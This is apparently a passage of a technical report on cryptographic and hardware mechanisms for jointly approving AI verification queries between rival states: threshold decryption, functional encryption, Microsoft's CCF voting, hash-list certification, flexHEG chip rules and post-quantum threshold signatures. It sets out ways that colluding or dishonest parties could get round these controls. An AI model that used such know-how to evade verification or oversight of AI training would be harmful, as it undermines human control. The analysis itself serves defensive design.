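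The operators of these servers never see the content of a request, so they can refuse it based only on who is asking and how often. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software didn't reliably establish who was asking. If an honest manufacturer connected to a corrupt server, an attacker could impersonate the manufacturer and evade the limit on lookups. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw. Sherman and colleagues also note that a single foundation generates the key and releases all software updates. Although several servers share the use of the key, the foundation can still change the program that uses it.

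### Opening every result

The keyholders can instead let someone else do the computing and control only who reads the answer. In threshold decryption, anyone can encrypt data with a joint public key, but a minimum number of keyholders must cooperate to decrypt it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it.

Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Tulva*, combine the two. State B encrypts its records, and any server can run the query on them without seeing the records or the answer. A public conversion step then prepares the encrypted answer for the keyholders. Each keyholder that consents multiplies its key share, sₖ, by a public part of the converted answer, c, and adds some random noise, eₖ:

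pₖ = sₖc + eₖ

This gives a partial decryption, and the noise prevents others from working out sₖ. Anyone who collects four partial decryptions can combine them with Shamir's coefficients to recover sc plus a small error, where s is the whole key. Subtracting this sum from another part of the converted answer leaves the result with a small error, which rounding removes. Large coefficients would magnify the noise, so Tulva chooses share positions that keep the coefficients small.

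Each keyholder can refuse to open any result, but whether it can change its mind after agreeing depends on the scheme. Tulva is asynchronous, so keyholders can contribute at different times without coordinating. If State A releases its partial decryption in January, someone can combine it with three others in June, and State A can't take it back. Once three keyholders have contributed, either of the other two can open the result alone. Interactive schemes require the participants to be online together for at least two rounds of messages, so a party can still back out between rounds. Cini and colleagues also explain how to tie a partial decryption to a particular context. A label such as "third quarter, keyholders only" would prevent anyone from combining the partial decryption with approvals given for a different purpose, though it wouldn't stop the recipients from passing on the answer.

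A colluding quorum could open more than query results, because the joint key decrypts anything encrypted with it, including State B's original records. Four keyholders who obtained those encrypted records could read them all without running a query. It would be safer for State B to keep its records in an enclave, which runs the signed query and encrypts only the answer with the joint key. A quorum could then open the list of runs but not the training data, as long as the enclave stayed secure and the quorum didn't sign a more revealing query.

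The enclave would also save a lot of computing. For a group of eight with a threshold of four, Tulva's conversion step takes 0.13 seconds, each partial decryption 0.64 milliseconds and the final combination 39 microseconds. Computing on encrypted data takes much longer. On a cloud machine with 128 virtual processors, finding the winner of an auction with four bidders took half a second, and ten rounds of transfers among 256 accounts took 98 seconds. These programs used tiny numbers, such as balances of no more than 4. Searching a large training set this way would probably be impractical.

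Tulva relies on a trusted dealer to create the keys, and Cini and colleagues leave an efficient replacement to future work. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) avoids the dealer by having several sites build a joint key in turn. The sites used this key to fit a survival model to lymphoma data, and the coefficients matched an unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². Every site had to supply a partial decryption for each total the fitting procedure needed, so any site could have stopped the procedure partway through.

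Requiring everyone to decrypt is also fragile. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election whose result could be decrypted only by three trustees together. Bruce Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his key and the association had to void the election. For the rerun, it lowered the threshold to two of the three trustees. Schneier treats the loss as an honest mistake, but in a dispute between rival states, the other parties could not tell a lost key from a refusal to decrypt.

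### Issuing a key for one function

In functional encryption, a key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Usually a central authority issues the keys, so it could read everything. *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (Chotard, Dufour Sans and colleagues, 2018) replaces that authority with the data owners. The scheme computes weighted sums, so the biological query would have to become a count, such as the total number of runs across all the states that used biological sequence data.

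Suppose State A has 3 such runs, State B has 5 and the bloc of smaller states has 2. After a joint setup, each party i holds a secret number sᵢ. Every quarter, the parties hash a label such as "2027, first quarter" to get a point H on an elliptic curve. Each encrypts its count xᵢ as

Cᵢ = xᵢB + sᵢH

where B is a fixed public point. If the secrets are 4, 9 and 7, the three encrypted counts add up to 10B + 20H. The key for the plain total is the sum of the secrets, 20. Its holder subtracts 20H, which leaves 10B, and tries small multiples of B until one matches. The answer is 10, and the individual counts stay hidden.

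To help create the key without revealing its secret, each party multiplies the secret by its weight in the sum and encrypts the product with a second copy of the scheme, which reveals only totals. The recipient can combine these messages into the key for the agreed function. Real keys are too large to recover from their hidden form by trial, so the scheme works with the key in that form using pairings, which multiply hidden numbers on elliptic curves. After setup, the parties can issue a new key with one message each.

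Every data owner has to contribute to a new key, so any one of them can stop the group from issuing it. The scheme has no 4-of-5 option. The civil-society body has no training runs to count, but it could join by submitting an encrypted zero every quarter. The others would then need its contribution to decrypt the total.

A party that approves a key approves its use on every quarter for which the parties have submitted data, including quarters before the key existed. It can block totals for future quarters by not submitting data, but it can't protect the data it has already submitted.

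Keys can also be combined to reveal something nobody approved. Suppose the parties issue a second key, 4 + 7 = 11, for the total of State A and the bloc. Anyone with both keys can subtract 11 from 20 to get State B's secret, 9, and then read State B's count for every quarter. Chotard and colleagues warn that enough independent keys reveal all the inputs, so State B has to check each new function against every key already issued before approving it. Even with a single key, State A and the bloc could work out State B's count by subtracting their own counts from the total.

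The scheme is efficient. Each encrypted number takes one curve point, and key generation and decryption times grow in proportion to the number of parties. *Decentralizing Inner-Product Functional Encryption* gives a general method for converting suitable schemes for weighted sums into decentralized ones. But a weighted sum can't search training data, and nothing in the encryption prevents State B from submitting 0 instead of 5. An enclave or some other checked process would have to produce the counts. According to Chotard and colleagues, the general schemes for arbitrary functions all relied on nonstandard cryptographic assumptions as of 2018.

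### One approval or many

Approving a rule once takes little effort and prevents any party from later hiding an embarrassing answer by withholding its key. But it also authorizes every later use of the rule, including uses a party would have refused if it had known what its data would contain. Approving each result avoids this problem but allows selective refusal. State B has its own records, so it can run the query privately before deciding whether to help open the answer, while the other keyholders can only guess what the answer is.

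The other parties can still learn something from a refusal. Suppose State B can block results, either with its own veto or with an ally's help. Out of 1,000 results, 100 would embarrass it, and it blocks 90 of those. Another 45 of the remaining 900 fail to open for innocent reasons, such as lost keys or legal reviews. Two-thirds of the unopened results (90 of 135) would then be embarrassing, so a refusal would justify a closer look. But if innocent failures rose to 450, the proportion would fall to one in six (90 of 540). A state that expects to have something to hide therefore has an incentive to refuse often and on principle, even when a result is harmless.

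The parties could discourage selective refusal by bundling answers. Tulva can pack 2,048 values into one encrypted batch. If a batch contained the answers from every data center for a whole quarter, State B could not hide its own answers without also blocking State A's.

| What the parties approve | When a party can refuse | Can it withdraw later? | What a colluding quorum could learn | Computing cost |
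|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule, signed once | Before the enclave loads the query | Only through another rule change or an expiry date | Anything that the enclave lets a signed query output | Low on protected graphics chips with large batches |
| A computation | Before or during each run | Yes, for future runs | All the shared data | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| A result | Before releasing its partial decryption | Yes, for results it hasn't helped open | Everything encrypted with the joint key | Milliseconds per partial decryption, but seconds or minutes to compute small programs on encrypted data |
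| A function | When the group issues the key | Only by withholding new data | Any input that the issued keys and the colluders' own data reveal | Low, but limited to weighted sums |

A rule signed once, with an expiry date, suits routine checks such as whether any run exceeded 10^27 operations. The answer is a single bit, and the check is most useful when no party can stop it in a quarter that goes badly for that party. Functional encryption could work for routine totals if the parties issue very few keys.

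A new query needs more caution, because the parties may not foresee what it will reveal. They could sign the biological query for a trial period, during which the enclave encrypts each answer and it takes four keyholders to decrypt it. If the first few answers contained only what they expected, the parties could then sign a standing rule.

Threshold decryption best suits a sensitive one-off disclosure, such as the details of a suspicious run. The enclave would encrypt those details with a joint key created for that disclosure alone, so approval to decrypt them wouldn't extend to anything else. Multi-party computation makes more sense when the parties don't trust any enclave and the question is simple enough, as with matching sequences against a list of hazards.

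## Systems in which members approve code, lists or chip rules

Joint approval works only if some machine enforces it, and designers have put that check in different places. In Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, the enclaves that run a shared service count members' votes before changing the service's code. In a scheme for detecting illegal images, users can verify that outside groups have certified a secret list. In a proposed design for AI chips, each chip does the checking.

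### Members, operators and a constitution

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for services that several organizations govern together on computers they don't trust. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a group of banks that keep their accounts in one system. Most requests credit or debit an account. One request, available only to a financial regulator, returns the names of account holders whose total funds exceed a threshold. This is in effect a verification query with a disclosure rule, since the code determines what is asked, what is returned and who receives it.

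CCF separates operators, such as a cloud company, who run the servers (called nodes), from consortium members, who vote on changes. Each node runs its program in an enclave, so an operator can't read the data or alter the program. The design still relies on the hardware, its manufacturer and the correctness of the code, and it assumes that operators won't deliberately shut the service down. CCF needs a majority of its nodes to make progress, so if each of the five keyholders ran one node, any three could stop the service by unplugging theirs, without casting a vote.

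The rules for voting are in a program called the constitution, which the members agree on before the service starts. Microsoft explains that it has three main functions. *Validate* checks that a proposal is well formed, *resolve* determines from the proposal and the votes so far whether it passes, and *apply* carries out a proposal that has passed.

The default version of *resolve* accepts a proposal once a strict majority of members have voted for it, such as three of four or three of five. Members can replace this rule with almost any rule they can write in code. They could give some members more weight or a veto, or set a different threshold for each type of action. For example, the five keyholders could require three votes to renew an existing query, but require votes from both states and one other party to add a query that reads training data.

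The *apply* function needs as much scrutiny as the vote count, because it can read and change all the data the service stores. An action that copied private records into a public table would bypass every disclosure rule. Howard and colleagues advise members to check that a proposal doesn't leak confidential information before voting on it.

### A query from proposal to enactment

Suppose the five keyholders use CCF with its default constitution, and the civil-society body wants to add the query on biological sequence data. It writes the query and its disclosure rule in JavaScript and puts them in a proposal, a short structured file that names an action (here, updating the service's application code) and its details. The civil-society body signs the file and sends it to a node. The enclave runs *validate*, then *resolve* with no votes, and gives the proposal an identifier.

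| Event | Votes in favor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The civil-society body submits the proposal | 0 | Open |
| The civil-society body votes yes | 1 | Open |
| State B votes no | 1 | Open |
| The bloc of smaller states votes yes | 2 | Open |
| State A votes yes | 3 | Accepted and applied |

The proposer has to vote separately, because submitting a proposal doesn't count as a vote for it. As soon as the third yes vote arrives, *apply* installs the query, even though the developers' association has not voted. It is then too late for the association to vote. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes the same process with three members, who admit a fourth by two votes to one.

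A ballot in CCF is also a small program. It can return a fixed yes or no, or it can inspect the proposal first. One of Microsoft's sample ballots approves a new certificate for a node only if it lasts no longer than 365 days. State A could write a ballot that approves the biological query only if the code sends its answers to the keyholders and nobody else. The ballot could also compare the whole proposal with the text State A's experts reviewed.

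Ballots can also read the current state of the service, and CCF reruns all of them whenever a new one arrives. A member can use this to guard against two queries that are harmless separately but revealing together, like the overlapping totals that expose one party's count. State A could vote yes on one query only if the other is not in force. If the other query passed first, State A's vote would become a no at the next count. Ballots have no further effect once their proposal passes.

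The rerun also offers some protection against stale votes. Each member can vote only once on a proposal, and under the sample voting rules a proposal that falls short of a majority stays open. An unconditional yes cast in January could therefore help pass a query in June. The proposer can withdraw an open proposal, but the other members can't take back their votes, so a cautious member has to write its conditions into the ballot at the start.

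CCF records every ballot and every proposal, including withdrawn ones, in an append-only ledger. It encrypts private application data but stores these governance records in plain text, each with the signature of the member who sent it. An auditor with a copy of the ledger can therefore check how each member voted without a decryption key.

To make tampering evident, CCF hashes the ledger's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole ledger. A node regularly signs that hash. CCF treats an entry as committed once a later signature covers it and a majority of nodes have copied that signature. A member can then obtain a receipt, which consists of the signature and the few hashes that connect the entry to it. A ledger of a million entries requires about 20 of these connecting hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. State B could use a receipt to prove to an outsider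 that the query passed despite its objection.

Someone could also submit a signed proposal to a service its author didn't intend. If each state had its own CCF service with the same five members, someone could copy a proposal written for State A's data centers and submit it to State B's service. Microsoft provides an action that ties a proposal to one service by naming that service's identity, and a constitution can reject any proposal that lacks this action.

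Microsoft's sample veto constitution rejects a proposal after a single vote against it, but it also accepts the proposal as soon as a majority have voted yes. With five members, State B could veto a proposed query only by voting no before the third yes vote, which might come before it had finished reading the query. Requiring all five members to vote yes would remove that deadline, but any member could then block a change by not voting.

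### Replacing the code inside the enclave

The biological query in this example is JavaScript, which CCF stores in its tables along with other data. Installing it doesn't change the program that the enclave hashed when it started, so attestation alone can't show which queries are active. An outsider would have to check the attestation to confirm that the node runs the approved version of CCF, then read the ledger to see which queries the members have installed.

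Changes to CCF itself, or to application code written in C++, do alter the hash. CCF keeps a list of approved hashes, known as code IDs, and members vote on each addition. When a new node tries to join, the existing nodes verify its attestation and check that its code ID is on the list. They give it the service's private key and the key to the encrypted data only if both checks pass, so an operator who starts a node with altered code that members have not approved does not get the keys. In an open service, the default rules also require a vote to admit the node itself.

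Under the default constitution, approving a new code ID cancels every other open proposal. If the biological query had two votes when a security update passed, its supporters would have to start again. The approval also leaves the previous code ID on the list, so members have to remove it separately to stop more nodes from running the old version.

Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* recommends replacing nodes one at a time, so the old and new code versions run together for a while and have to be compatible. If an operator shut down most of the old nodes first, the rest couldn't form the majority needed to admit new ones.

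Requiring members to approve code changes can delay urgent repairs. Microsoft's *Governance* describes two arrangements. In the first, the operators aren't members and can't read the data or change the code, so even a security patch must wait until the members vote. In the second, an operator is a member that can update the code alone. It can fix a flaw within hours, but it could also install a version that bypasses the constitution. Microsoft acknowledges that this arrangement weakens any limits the constitution places on the operator. SecureDNA's foundation has similar power through its software releases.

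For States A and B, the first arrangement is probably safer, even if it leaves a known flaw open for longer. They could agree in advance on a quick review procedure for emergencies. If they gave a cloud company the power to patch, a vote of all five on each query would offer little protection from that company or from a government able to compel it.

CCF is in commercial use. Howard and colleagues report that two Microsoft services, Azure Confidential Ledger and Azure Managed CCF, ran on it in production. Microsoft is now retiring the managed service and directing customers to the ledger. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists the ledger as generally available. Customers did not fully control the managed service, because a membership list in Microsoft's *Add and remove members from an Azure Managed CCF resource* includes an operator member owned by Microsoft Azure.

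In its *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), the security firm IOActive examined another service built on CCF. It reported, as an informational finding, that the service exposes CCF's governance and node management interfaces alongside the one for ordinary requests, although separate groups should use them. In a verification system, it would make sense to separate the machines that submit rule changes from those that request routine answers.

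### Recovering the service after a crash

If most of the nodes fail at once, the enclaves lose the key to the private data. To prevent a permanent loss, CCF encrypts that key with a second key, splits the second key using Shamir's method, and encrypts each share for one member. Any k of the n shares are enough to recover the data. This k-of-n rule is separate from the rule for passing proposals.

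Recovery begins when an operator starts a new network from a saved copy of the ledger. The public records, including the governance history, are readable immediately. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, a member then proposes opening the recovered service, naming its old and new identities, and the members vote. After the vote passes, members decrypt and submit their own shares. The members who submit shares don't have to be the ones who voted yes.

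Unless the founders choose another number, k, the number of shares needed to recover the private data, equals the initial number of members. The five keyholders would then need only three votes to add a query but all five shares to recover the data. State B could lose the vote on biological data, wait for a serious crash and then block recovery by refusing to submit its share. A single lost key would also prevent recovery, as it did in the cryptographers' election of 2025.

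The members can vote to change k to any number from 1 to the number of members who hold shares. They would have to do so while the service is running, since three shares of a key split five ways reveal nothing. A low k is dangerous because any k members who decrypt their shares and obtain a copy of the ledger can work out the key and read the private data on their own computers, outside any enclave. At k = 1, each of them could do so alone. With the default constitution, three of the five members can make that change.

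State B therefore has good reason to keep its training data out of the shared ledger. The CCF service could hold only the approved queries and the record of votes. State B's own enclave would check that record before running a query on data stored elsewhere.

A recovery can also bring back old rules. CCF can restart from a single copy of the ledger, but Howard and colleagues warn that the copy may lack some committed entries. If the members removed a query on Tuesday and the operator restored Monday's copy, the query would be in force again. The service's new identity shows that a recovery took place, and a member with a receipt for Tuesday's removal could prove that an entry was missing. Members should compare the restored ledger with their own records before voting to open the service.

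Some designs avoid having to gather the members. A code contribution by gaurav137 (2024) lets CCF designate one member, called a recovery owner, who can recover a service alone. The intended owner is an automated recovery service for Microsoft's confidential clean rooms, and the other members' shares are kept for emergencies. This makes recovery faster, but the parties then have to examine the recovery service's code, and who controls it, as closely as they do for the main service.

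### Approval by the owners of the data

Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes a service that uses CCF for a task close to verification. Organizations run queries on their combined datasets inside enclaves, without showing one another the raw data. CCF manages the membership and checks, before a query runs, that every party whose dataset the query uses has approved it.

Under that rule, the approvers depend on the query. A query on State B's training runs would need only State B's consent, and a query comparing the two states' runs would need both. The other three keyholders would have no say unless a query used their data. This protects data owners well, but it suits partners better than rivals under inspection, because State B could refuse any query about itself even if the other four keyholders supported it.

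Each data owner also lists the columns that queries may read. State B could let queries read the date and size of each run but not the researchers' names or project titles. A query can set a minimum number of input rows, below which it won't run, and a minimum group size, below which it omits a group from the output. Whoever writes the query can propose these limits, and the other parties can review them.

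Minimum group sizes were designed to stop people from identifying individuals, such as patients in a hospital dataset. In AI verification, they could hide the violations the parties are looking for. For example, if a query counts runs above 10^27 operations in each data center and drops any count below five, a data center with one such run would be missing from the results, just like one with none. A yes-or-no answer covering all the data centers would reveal the violation without identifying the site.

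The analytics service is still in limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to use it in production or for personal data. It therefore provides no evidence of how well joint approval works when the data are sensitive.

The enclave tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied a 2-of-2 approval rule to one computation on real secrets, with the developer and the evaluator as the approvers. A clean room could extend joint approval to more data owners, and the CCF constitution could add approvers who own no data, such as the civil-society body.

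### Certifying a list that has to stay secret

CCF's public record is a poor fit for a query whose contents must stay secret. If a proposal contained a list of hazardous DNA sequences, someone planning to make a pathogen could read it in the ledger and look for sequences the list missed. The proposal could contain only the list's hash, but members would then need another way to see what they were approving.

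Online services usually detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change little when someone resizes or compresses an image. End-to-end encryption prevents this comparison by hiding the images from the service. Private hash matching lets the service learn which images match its list without seeing the others, and keeps the list hidden from users.

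Apple proposed such a system for iCloud Photos in 2021. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that civil-society groups feared such systems would quickly expand to other kinds of content, especially under pressure from foreign governments. Users could not tell if this happened, because the list is secret. Apple promised to use only entries supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions, but the secrecy also makes that promise hard to check.

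Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three protocols that let the public check more of the system:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list.
- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged their content.

Users can't read the list, so for certification they need, besides the groups' signatures, evidence that the scrambled version used for matching came from the version the groups signed. Zero-knowledge proofs can supply this evidence without revealing the entries. In ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the page *citp/public-verification* tags the paper's software with both zero-knowledge and BLS signatures. With BLS, several groups could issue one merged certificate. Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as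 practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems.

"Public Verification for Private Hash Matching" divides criticisms of these systems into doubts about the list and doubts about the implementation, and says that technology alone can't fully resolve either. A valid certificate proves that external groups approved a list, but the public still has to trust that they examined it properly and had good grounds for each entry.

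Certification would be most useful to the five keyholders for a hazard list like SecureDNA's. Suppose State A, the bloc and the civil-society body inspect the list and certify it. State B would see three valid signatures, but it might suspect that State A had added harmless sequences from State B's vaccine program in order to track it. Letting State B inspect the list would resolve that suspicion, but it would also show State B which dangerous sequences the screening missed, and the other parties may think State B is the most likely to exploit that.

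The second protocol could help here, because State B could ask for proof that a particular harmless sequence isn't on the list. But if State B has to name the sequence, it reveals its interest in that sequence. Anyone allowed to make unlimited requests could also test dangerous sequences until they found one the screening would miss. The original protocol deals with particular lawful content, so a version for DNA would need someone to decide which sequences qualify and how many requests each party may make.

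Under the third protocol, if the system flagged a harmless run, State B would eventually learn of it and could challenge the entry responsible. By then, the other keyholders would already have seen the result.

Matching systems can also limit disclosure by requiring a minimum number of matches. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes an earlier scheme in which a server receives an encrypted report of every incident but can open the reports only after a set number of violations. In AI verification, such a rule could keep the details of flagged runs sealed until, say, ten runs had matched, so that one false alarm wouldn't expose a project. But this threshold counts matches and doesn't require any keyholder's approval, so a party that could edit the list could reach it by adding enough common sequences.

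The same paper argues against matching schemes that depend on two servers not colluding. Colluding servers can read the user's request, and the paper describes their independence as an unproven assumption for encrypted messaging. Rival states might be more believable than two companies as non-colluding operators, at least while they remain rivals.

### Chips that accept only signed rules

CCF and hash matching both check approvals in software. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a 2025 proposal, would check them in the AI hardware itself. A separate processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor how the owner uses the chip, and apply a set of rules. In the basic configuration, it would accept new rules only when a fixed set of approvers, such as the major states, has signed them.

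Such a device could also enforce rules, such as one that requires a report whenever a training run passes 10^27 operations, or one that stops the run. Approvers who sign a rule would then control what the owner can compute as well as what others learn about it, so a mistaken or hostile rule could do much more damage than a badly written query.

David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the proposal, has set out a specification in which anyone can read the rules in force on a chip, but the data and models stay private. State B's engineers could therefore examine a rule before it reached their data centers, which they couldn't do with a secret list of hazards.

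The specification allows updates as often as every ten minutes, or up to 144 a day. No ministry could review so many, so the approvers would have to automate most of their signatures. Each might write a program that signs any update within agreed bounds and sends the rest to its officials, much as a CCF ballot can accept a certificate valid for up to 365 days. The important human decision would then be whether to approve that program. The five keyholders could reserve rapid updates for minor adjustments, such as correcting a faulty measurement, and require a slower process for anything that disclosed more data.

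Dalrymple's quorum can also change its own membership. With a 4-of-5 rule, four approvers could sign a new list of keys that replaced the civil-society body's key with another organization's, and the chips would check later rules against the new list. This avoids recalling every chip when a member leaves.

However, a chip that was offline during the change would still trust the old list. To catch up, it would need to receive every membership change in order, with each new list signed by the previous quorum. It would also need to store the latest list so that nobody could make it accept an older one. The owner of a data center could keep its chips offline to avoid a rule it disliked. Rules that expire unless the quorum renews them would limit how long the owner could avoid the rule this way.

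A threshold signature would avoid these updates because the public key stored in the chips could stay the same. However, old shares would also remain valid, which is a serious drawback for hardware that might stay in a data center for years.

As of early December 2026, flexHEG remains a proposal, and no publicly known AI chip has rules set by a quorum of rival states. Some of the parts exist separately. The Nvidia H100 used in the 2024 evaluation trial can run code in a protected mode and attest to it, and CCF's software can count members' votes. But the owner of an H100 can still turn off the protected mode and train a model without any approved rules.

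## The technical assumptions behind joint approval

A 4-of-5 rule is supposed to guarantee that no query changes without four approvals. This guarantee holds only if nobody can forge a keyholder's signature or write a second query with the same hash as an approved one. The device in the data center must also reject every unapproved query, even if its owner or manufacturer wants it to accept one, and the programs that make and count signatures must contain no serious errors. Colluding or deceived keyholders can also defeat the rule with genuine signatures.

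### The mathematics behind the signatures

FROST relies on the difficulty of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which is finding the private key x from the public points B and X = xB. The best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁶ steps for Ed25519.

Threshold ECDSA splits the signature that Bitcoin has long used. It relies on the same problem, but its equation is more awkward than Schnorr's:

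s = (h + rx) / k

Here h is the hash of the message, k is a secret nonce and r comes from the public point kB. Dividing by k means multiplying two secret numbers, 1/k and x, so the keyholders can't simply add up partial signatures. Many protocols do the multiplication with Paillier encryption, which is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, so these threshold versions can fail in ways that ordinary ECDSA can't.

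A BLS signature is the point xH, where x is the secret key and H is the message hashed to a point on a curve. Each keyholder multiplies H by its share of x and publishes the result, and Shamir's coefficients combine these results into xH. A forger who doesn't have x would have to compute xH from H, a fixed public point B and the public key xB. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem on that curve can do this.

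Threshold RSA relies on factoring. The public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a signature is h^d mod N, where d is the private key. In the simplest version, three keyholders hold numbers that add up to d, and they multiply their partial signatures:

h^d₁ × h^d₂ × h^d₃ = h^d (mod N)

Anyone who factors N can compute d. A large enough quantum computer could solve both the factoring and discrete logarithm problems, so it would break all four schemes.

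Splitting a private key does not protect it from an attacker who can work it out from the public key. Such an attacker needs none of the shares, so a 5-of-5 rule is no safer against this attack than a 1-of-5 rule.

A forged threshold signature also looks like a real one. With a 3-of-5 threshold, State A might see a new query take effect and assume that three of the other states had approved it. Under a multisignature policy, the forger has to sign as particular keyholders, and each of them would know that it hadn't signed.

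Both kinds of approval also depend on the hash function. If State A could find two queries with the same hash, it could submit the harmless one for signature and load the other. With SHA-256, finding such a pair should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### The findings of December 2026

On December 5, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the findings neither pose an immediate threat to the public nor affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to resist quantum computers.

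Three days earlier, US security agencies had said that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The Financial Times, as cited by the news site Bloomingbit, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version with 2,048-bit keys.

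None of this shows that anyone can forge a FROST signature, but the public record doesn't rule it out, and an agreement between rival states might last for decades. FROST, threshold ECDSA and BLS could all be vulnerable, whatever the threshold, if the weaknesses affect elliptic curves. A threshold scheme that produces standard ML-DSA signatures would avoid these particular weaknesses, provided its method of splitting the key doesn't rely on the older mathematics.

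The parties have more time to replace signatures than encryption. A forged approval works only while the enclaves accept the old key, so switching keys in time prevents the damage. But anyone can copy an encrypted answer today and decrypt it years later, once a method exists, without asking any keyholder.

### Splitting a post-quantum signature

ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature. The signer computes

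z = y + cs

where s is the private key, c is the challenge and y is a random mask. However, these are now long lists of numbers, and the verifier accepts z only if every number in it is small. Large solutions would be easy to find without the key.

Keeping z small leaks information about the key. Suppose one entry of cs lies between −5 and 5, and the signer draws the mask evenly from −100 to 100. If z comes out as 104, cs must be 4 or 5. The signer therefore discards any z outside the range −95 to 95 and starts again. Every value inside that range is equally likely whatever cs is, so the accepted signatures reveal nothing about the key. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 1,024 such entries. All of them must pass this test, and the signature must also pass a second check, so a single signer needs about four attempts on average.

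*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes a harder version of this problem that arises with several signers. A discarded candidate can leak the key, so the keyholders have to agree to discard it without showing it to one another. Adding partial signatures also makes the numbers larger. *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, explains that this weakens the final signature and limits how far the Schnorr approach can be applied. Shamir's shares worsen the problem because they are spread across the whole range of remainders and are rarely small.

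Celi and colleagues solve this with a scheme like Shamir's padlocks. For a 3-of-5 rule, the private key is the sum of ten small secrets, which the keyholders hold in the same pattern as the keys to his ten locks, so any three keyholders have all ten. The three signers divide the secrets so that nobody uses more than four. Each signer checks its own partial signature and withholds it if it would reveal too much. If all three partial signatures pass, the signers add them and check that the total is small enough.

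If each signer passes with probability p, all three pass with probability p³. At p = 1/2, all three pass in one attempt out of eight. Celi and colleagues therefore run several copies of the protocol in parallel and choose their settings so that each attempt succeeds at least half the time.

When three of five keyholders must sign, each signing attempt takes about 2.2 milliseconds of computing per keyholder on a laptop. It takes 5 milliseconds when four must sign, but only 2.8 when all five must, because each keyholder then has one secret. With four signers on machines in Taipei, Virginia and London, an attempt took about three-quarters of a second.

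Quorus, the scheme from Bienstock and colleagues, instead runs most of the signing as a multi-party computation. It works for any number of parties but takes many more rounds. It also assumes an honest majority, so it can't give the five keyholders the full protection of a 4-of-5 or 5-of-5 rule, which should hold even if three of them collude.

Other designs use a different signature scheme that is easier to split among signers. T-Raccoon and Ringtail use lattice-based schemes that don't need to discard signing attempts, but an enclave that checks only standard ML-DSA would reject their signatures. The table uses the figures that Celi and colleagues report for the lowest security level.

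| Scheme | Maximum number of parties | Rounds | Data sent per keyholder | Signature size | Standard ML-DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | 6 | 3 per attempt | 73.5 kB per attempt at 3-of-5 | 2.4 kB | Yes |
| Quorus, with five parties | No fixed limit | 23 or 79, plus preparation | 1.5 MB or 0.7 MB, plus preparation | 2.4 kB | Yes |
| T-Raccoon | 1,024 | 3 | 40 kB | 12.4 kB | No |
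| Ringtail | 1,024 | 2 | 613 kB | 13.4 kB | No |

The limit of six parties matters less for states that change a query a few times a year than it would for a busy web server. Celi and colleagues estimate that an attempt with eight parties would require up to 70 MB from each, which those states could easily handle.

Hash-based signatures are harder still to split. They depend only on hash functions, and in *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum*, Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues explain that this lack of algebraic structure usually prevents threshold versions. They instead have each party sign separately, and someone then computes a short proof that all the signatures are valid. Signatures built from simulated multi-party computations are also hard to split. In *Threshold Signatures in the Head*, Feneuil, Rivain and colleagues (2026) cite recent results showing that doing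 so requires either very heavy joint computation or signatures whose size grows with the number of signers.

A multisignature policy avoids all of this, because each keyholder makes an ordinary signature alone. The keyholders could even use different algorithms, so that breaking one would expose only some of the keys. Better still, each could sign every rule change with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, so that a forger would have to break both. At the highest security level, the two signatures take about 34 kilobytes per keyholder, which is trivial for a rule change. SLH-DSA also requires little additional trust, since the enclave already relies on a hash function to identify the approved query.

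### How secure the lattice schemes are

ML-DSA's security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save space and time, it uses lattices with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026, Anthropic released papers showing that a quantum computer could exploit this structure.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* on November 30, 2026. Some CIRG members had received the findings in advance. The assessment describes a quantum attack in which the number of operations grows quasi-polynomially with n, the size of each structured block. The value of an exponential function such as 2ⁿ is squared when n doubles, while a quasi-polynomial function such as n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024 to 2¹²¹ at n = 2,048.

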